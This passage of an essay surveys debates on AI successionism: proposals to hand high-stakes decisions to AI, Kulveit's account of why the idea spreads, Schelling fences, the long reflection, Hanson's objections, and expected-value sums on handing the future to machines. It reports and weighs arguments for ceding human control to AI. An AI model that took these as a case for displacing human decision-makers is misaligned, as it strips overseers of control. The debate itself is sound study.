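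A separate dispute concerns who should make decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, once developers have aligned and tested them well. Critics call this "handoverism". *Being Against Handoverism* (Zvi Mowshowitz) relays an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that critics see a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, denies that there is a silent consensus in favour of handing over. People could accept this proposal and still expect humans to flourish for millions of years. But it has also moved from permission to requirement, because its supporters now say that wise machines should govern, not merely that they could govern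 well.

### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people find successionism attractive, leaving aside whether it is true. In his account, many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to expect that machines will make human achievements obsolete, and frightening to imagine a future without value. An ideology that treats AI as our rightful heir relieves all of these feelings, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and expect the future to turn out well.

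Kulveit argues that people keep recombining old ideas until some combination fits these needs, and that successful combinations spread whether or not they are true. The old ideas include disgust at human cruelty, the extension of moral concern to new kinds of beings, the view of machines as our children, and the belief that history is moving in one direction anyway. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people closest to the development of powerful AI, which would fit the guest list in New York.

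Kulveit's account may be right, but it doesn't refute successionism. People often have comforting motives for believing things that are true, and a patient who badly wants a lump to be harmless may be right that it is. Opposition to successionism can also be explained by motive. Shiller attributes resistance to his conclusion to our attachment to our own existence, which is just as convenient to believe in as a glorious machine future. Neither explanation shows whether the Future Beneficence Principle is true or whether artificial lives could be much better than ours. Kulveit's account can, however, weaken an argument for successionism that relies on how many AI researchers accept it. If many of them would find it comforting whether or not it was true, their agreement is weak evidence for it.

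Kulveit believes successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, and he gives his reasons in an appendix. He says most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways of replacing humanity would involve force or trickery. He also thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any decision to hand over the future should wait until they have. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the likely successions would be good.

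Shiller's paper supports only the modest claim. His thesis applies once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and he assumes we will be able to choose their traits. Someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose building machines whose traits nobody knows how to choose.

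## Acting without an exact line

Even if nobody ever finds out exactly which successors would be acceptable, people will have to decide what to build, allow and prevent. They will probably do this through a long series of small decisions, each of which may change the people who make the next one.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Next, he is offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would behave almost exactly as before and could give the money to a charity that saves lives. After he takes the pill, he is offered another $1 million to take the same pill again.

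Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five points less pacifist, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he thinks 90% would be fine. The 90% Gandhi is content with 85%, and so on until he is killing people. Quinn's self-torturer also went wrong one step at a time, but he kept his preferences and wanted to go back. Gandhi won't, because the pills remove the pacifism that would have made him regret taking them.

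Gandhi could refuse even the first pill, but then he would turn down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly matters. Alexander recommends a *Schelling fence* instead. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option people settle on because it stands out, even if others would do as well. It becomes a fence when people credibly commit in advance to defend it. Gandhi could swear to stop after five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

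| Policy | Money | Pacifism left |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every pill | $0 | 100% |
| Commit to stopping at five | $5 million | 95% |
| Judge each pill when it is offered | Up to $100 million | None |

By the original Gandhi's standards, the middle policy is best, and it would still be best if he had chosen four pills or six. Moving the fence by one pill changes the result by only a million dollars and a point of pacifism, while having no fence would make him lose everything he cares about. A line among successors could be arbitrary in the same harmless way. People might have an excellent reason to draw a line somewhere even if they have no good reason to choose one place over the next.

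Alexander has the same problem with computer games. He means to stop playing at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they still do at 12:10. It helps to compare stopping at midnight with the probable alternative, playing until sunrise. Gandhi should judge the sixth pill the same way. It is a good bargain on its own, but a terrible one if taking it means giving up his only rule.

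### When a fence fails

A fence works only if the later Gandhi can't take it down. The 95% Gandhi would like to swear a new oath at 90%, and he cares less about why he swore the old one. The friend is a better safeguard because the friend isn't taking the pills, but a civilisation has no such friend. It could write a constitution that forbids certain successors, but later generations would have to enforce it, and their values would have drifted.

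A limit also has to be easy to recognize, as midnight is a more obvious cutoff than 12:10. A rule that successors must keep 90% of our values would be almost useless, since nobody could tell when a generation had broken it. It would be easier to defend a rule that no machine may hold an office from which people can't remove it. But that rule limits power, and we couldn't use it to judge which machines would make good successors.

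Some of the fence's defenders must be willing to protect things they don't care about. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each followed by 1% of the population, and 49% atheists who hate them all. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains, so they let the government ban each in turn. The remaining religions now make up only 48% of the population, so the atheists can ban any of them.

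But exceptions don't always lead to collapse. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without banning other unpopular opinions. Alexander suggests tradition may have made this exception a new fence. So people can sometimes move a fence safely, though they may not know in advance whether the new one will hold.

A more basic difficulty is that Alexander's example assumes the pills make Gandhi worse. If each pill had removed 1% of a prejudice, the same oath would have left him with 95% of it. Committing in advance makes sense when people have more reason to trust their present judgement than their later one. That is likely when selection or manipulation will change their judgement, and much less likely when open argument will change it.

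### Putting off what people can't undo

Alexander also mentions a simpler danger, which he hesitates to call a slippery slope. People who let their government monitor every phone call and public place may find it very hard to resist a military coup, because they can't organise in secret. Since some steps remove people's power to refuse later ones, an obvious policy is to allow changes that people could still reverse and postpone the rest.

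William MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an ambitious version called the *long reflection*. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible and immensely important, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Nobody would then have to decide today whether a doubtful successor was acceptable.

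MacAskill has since treated the long reflection as one example of a *viatopia*. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines this as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers look for. People in a viatopia would have plenty of material goods and scientific knowledge, face little risk of catastrophe, and be able to avoid wars. They would also keep many futures possible and arrange their debates so that better arguments tended to win.

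He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have found most past utopias appalling. *Protopians*, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligent AI arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to choose between them. For example, they may have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

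Two items on his provisional list could conflict. He wants to keep options open, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the institutions that keep them open. People who later came to think those institutions were a mistake would not have the option of easily overturning them.

If the person with Gandhi's pills also sold an antidote, every dose would be reversible, but the 50% Gandhi wouldn't buy it, because he wouldn't think anything was wrong with him. Changes in what people want can be irreversible in practice even when anyone could undo them in a day. To keep a future open, a society needs both the means to reach it and some members who would still want to.

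### The case against a long wait

Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 post titled *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In the extracts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, local choices are correlated and often add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more global control than preventing nuclear war. People would also get used to an unchanging world of philosophical discussion and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

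One participant in the discussion replied that a long reflection could permit changes that were hard to reverse and forbid only those that were irreversible in principle. Another answered that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if you ignore how hard reversal would be. Taking that difficulty into account brings back the original problem, because "too hard to reverse" has no exact boundary either. The policy could still rule out clear cases, such as killing everybody or sending out self-copying probes that nobody could recall.

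The veto seems easier to fix. A pause could end automatically unless people voted to renew it, so a small group couldn't prolong it. That wouldn't help if nearly everyone came to prefer a world without change and kept voting to renew the pause. Other participants noted that people lived for tens of thousands of years with very little technological change, and that many still resist change now. This makes a long reflection more feasible than Hanson suggests, but it also makes his fear of an endless one more reasonable.

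People may not be able to postpone some decisions. One participant doubted that any society could forbid people to live past 120 for thousands of years while it considered whether agelessness was wise. Another pointed out that in Ord's timetable, humanity reflects after it has dealt with the main threats to its survival. By then people may already have created powerful AI and settled much of what they were supposed to reflect on.

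Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that we lose about 10^14 potential lives for every second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies, assuming ten billion people could live around each star. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so a utilitarian should accept the delay if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

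By this reasoning, a reflection of 10,000 years would lose only a thousandth of 1% of the total. The risks during the wait matter far more. A 1% chance that the reflection never ends would alone create an expected loss about a thousand times as large as the loss from the delay. A yearly risk of ruin of one in a million would do about the same damage over the 10,000 years. So people who support a long wait need to show that they could end it and survive it, but they don't need to worry much about its length.

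The calculation also gives possible people the same weight as actual ones. If we give special weight to people alive now, as Barnett does when he counts deaths from curable diseases, even a thirty-year wait is a large loss.

### Sharing with people who like paperclips

We could also divide the future among different values. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s and wants mainly to make paperclips. Its members obey the law and treat others kindly. They keep boxes of paperclips in their backyards, and the richer ones own warehouses. Most people in a liberal society would find this odd but leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors.

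Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two fears about a paperclip maximizer. One is that it will kill people, take their property and overthrow the government. The other is that it will end up using most of the universe for something worthless. Liberal norms permit forceful defence against the first, but give much less support for using force to prevent the second, because they allow people wide freedom over what belongs to them.

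Carlsmith then imagines that the sect's members work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and by entirely honest means come to hold more power than all other groups combined. They still respect everybody's rights, and other people have room for love and music on estates that are enormous by today's standards. But nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, which would not justify the violence we may use against an invader.

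The freedom Carlsmith defends has limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, and he thinks nobody will be allowed to torture digital minds on a home computer either. He would also include artificial minds in the arrangement, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure for combining everyone's corrected wishes counts only human beings. If we already share the world with machines that deserve moral concern, Carlsmith thinks it would be speciesist to leave them out because they aren't human. And if we left them out because their values differ from ours, we could exclude many people on the same grounds.

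Whether sharing is better than gambling depends partly on how value grows with resources. Suppose two groups could either split the galaxies equally or toss a coin for all of them. If twice the galaxies are always worth twice as much to a group, each group expects half the maximum value either way. If returns diminish, with value growing as the square root of a group's share, an equal split gives each group about 71% of the maximum, while the coin toss still gives it 50% on average. Groups whose desires are easy to satisfy therefore have the most to gain from sharing.

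Respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future, as Carlsmith's example of the traders in staples and thumbtacks showed. People who value love and joy would also have to keep some power.

### Competition after the division

Anyone who spends time on love and music may find it hard to keep power. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which competition among technologically advanced beings could remove what we value. In the first, uploaded minds replace more and more of their mental functions with efficient standard modules, until the economy is full of very capable systems and nobody is conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious but have no fun. Bostrom suggests that humour, dancing and art may have lasted in our species partly because they displayed abilities that were hard to fake. If future minds can check one another's abilities more efficiently,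 those who still dance will waste resources and fall behind those who don't.

Nobody in these stories breaks a contract or invades a neighbour. Bostrom thinks beings who care about such things couldn't solve the problem separately, because each group that held back would fall behind. They would need a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-making order at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax ruthless efficiency or subsidise the things that efficiency threatened.

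The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, which discusses the same danger, also lists strong global coordination without a world government, and *defensive advantage*. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a community of musicians could keep its one galaxy for ever, even if its neighbours grew a thousand times larger. The community might still lose the race for unclaimed galaxies, so defensive advantage would protect a share of the future, but not necessarily a large one.

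*Singleton* argues that greater global coordination would reduce most of the large risks to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics. But a world government that provided this coordination could also become a stable tyranny with modern surveillance, which could ruin the future by itself.

Hanson worries about a less brutal government. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he reasons that a world government set up to restrain competition, overpopulation and value drift would see distant colonies as a threat. It couldn't supervise them closely across light years, and a single colony that escaped and expanded could undo everything the government had achieved. The easiest solution would be to ban colonies. *Our Likely Future Filter* treats such a ban as the biggest obstacle between humanity and the stars. Hanson thinks even a full-scale nuclear war is less likely to stop us permanently,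 because Earth can support advanced life for another half billion years and a new civilisation could arise.

He also suspects that such a government would decay. *Will World Government Rot?* compares it to large software systems, which become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, and to firms, which grow more slowly as they age. New programs and firms can replace old ones, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. The comparison is suggestive at best, and Hanson presents the idea as a question. He notes that Earth's biosphere keeps accumulating innovations even though it has no outside competitor either. There is, however, a great deal of competition within it. One reader concluded that a world government should handle planet-wide threats and basic rights and leave almost everything else to others.

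*Beware Competent World Govt* raises the opposite worry. Hanson has long promoted *futarchy*, in which people set measurable goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He now fears that a futarchy that aimed to last as long as possible and please its residents might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank to zero.

These fears are hard to reconcile, since a decaying government would struggle to enforce a ban for half a billion years. Hanson answers that once nothing was left to invent, the government would only have to maintain its control. Even if he is right, his argument counts mainly against authorities that nobody can remove, and less against a treaty that postpones one kind of decision and then expires.

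### Betting on a doubtful successor

Someone who can't wait or share might weigh the possible futures by their probability. Suppose a council must leave the future either to humans or to the Makers, the machines that write symphonies and treat one another kindly but feel nothing. The council values the human future at 1. The Makers could spread much further, so their future is worth 4 if lives without experience can have worth, and 0 if they can't. The council can't find out by experiment which is true. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty* because the doubt is about what matters.

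If *p* is the probability that the Makers' future is worthless, its expected worth is 4 × (1 − *p*).

| Chance that the Makers' future is worthless | Human future | Makers' future | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.6 | Makers |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 | Humans |

The council should hand over the universe unless it is at least 75% sure that the Makers' future would be worthless. It should therefore hand over even if it is 60% sure, which many people will find hard to accept. The threshold also depends heavily on the number 4. If the Makers' future might be worth 100 instead, the threshold rises to 99%. An enthusiast could therefore justify any handover by describing a sufficiently glorious future.

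The council can fairly ask where such numbers come from, because a person who thinks only experience matters and a person who thinks achievement matters have no common unit for comparing a human life with a symphony that nobody hears. The result may also change if some futures are worse than nothing. Suppose the council is now 60% confident that the Makers' future is worth 4, but sees a 10% chance that the Makers suffer terribly, which would make their future worth −20. The expected worth falls to 0.4, and the council should keep the human future even though it thinks the Makers' future would probably be better.

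MacAskill uses similar arithmetic to compare improving the future with making our survival more likely. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports his claim that raising the value of the future, if we survive, from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would be as good as removing all risk of our not surviving. The figures fit an 80% chance of survival, because an 80% chance of 12.5% is worth the same as a certain 10%. He concedes that nobody knows how easy such an improvement would be, and considers this the strongest argument against his view.

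### How much people would have to agree on

Weighing futures by probability requires the most agreement about values, because people who disagree about the Makers will assign different values to the same futures. An individual can still use this method to decide what to work on, but it can't settle the public disagreement.

People can defend the same limit for different reasons. One person might oppose giving machines positions of authority they can't be removed from because she believes only humans have souls, and another because he doubts that anyone has tested the machines properly. But they have to agree on what the limit is, and keep agreeing after the first tempting exception comes up.

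Waiting requires less agreement about values. An admirer of the Makers and a sceptic can both see the point of finding out more first, unless the admirer thinks every year without them is a tragedy. But everyone who could act alone would have to cooperate, since a single government or company could end the wait for all the others by going ahead.

Sharing can work without everyone taking part, provided that those who join can defend themselves against those who don't. They must agree on who owns what and on what nobody may do even in their own territory, and Carlsmith accepts that these rules aren't neutral. A utilitarian who wants every star turned into pleasure would have to settle for a few of them. Sharing is also harder to reverse than waiting, because people who have waited can still divide the galaxies later, but nobody can call independent colonies back to think it over once they have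 left.
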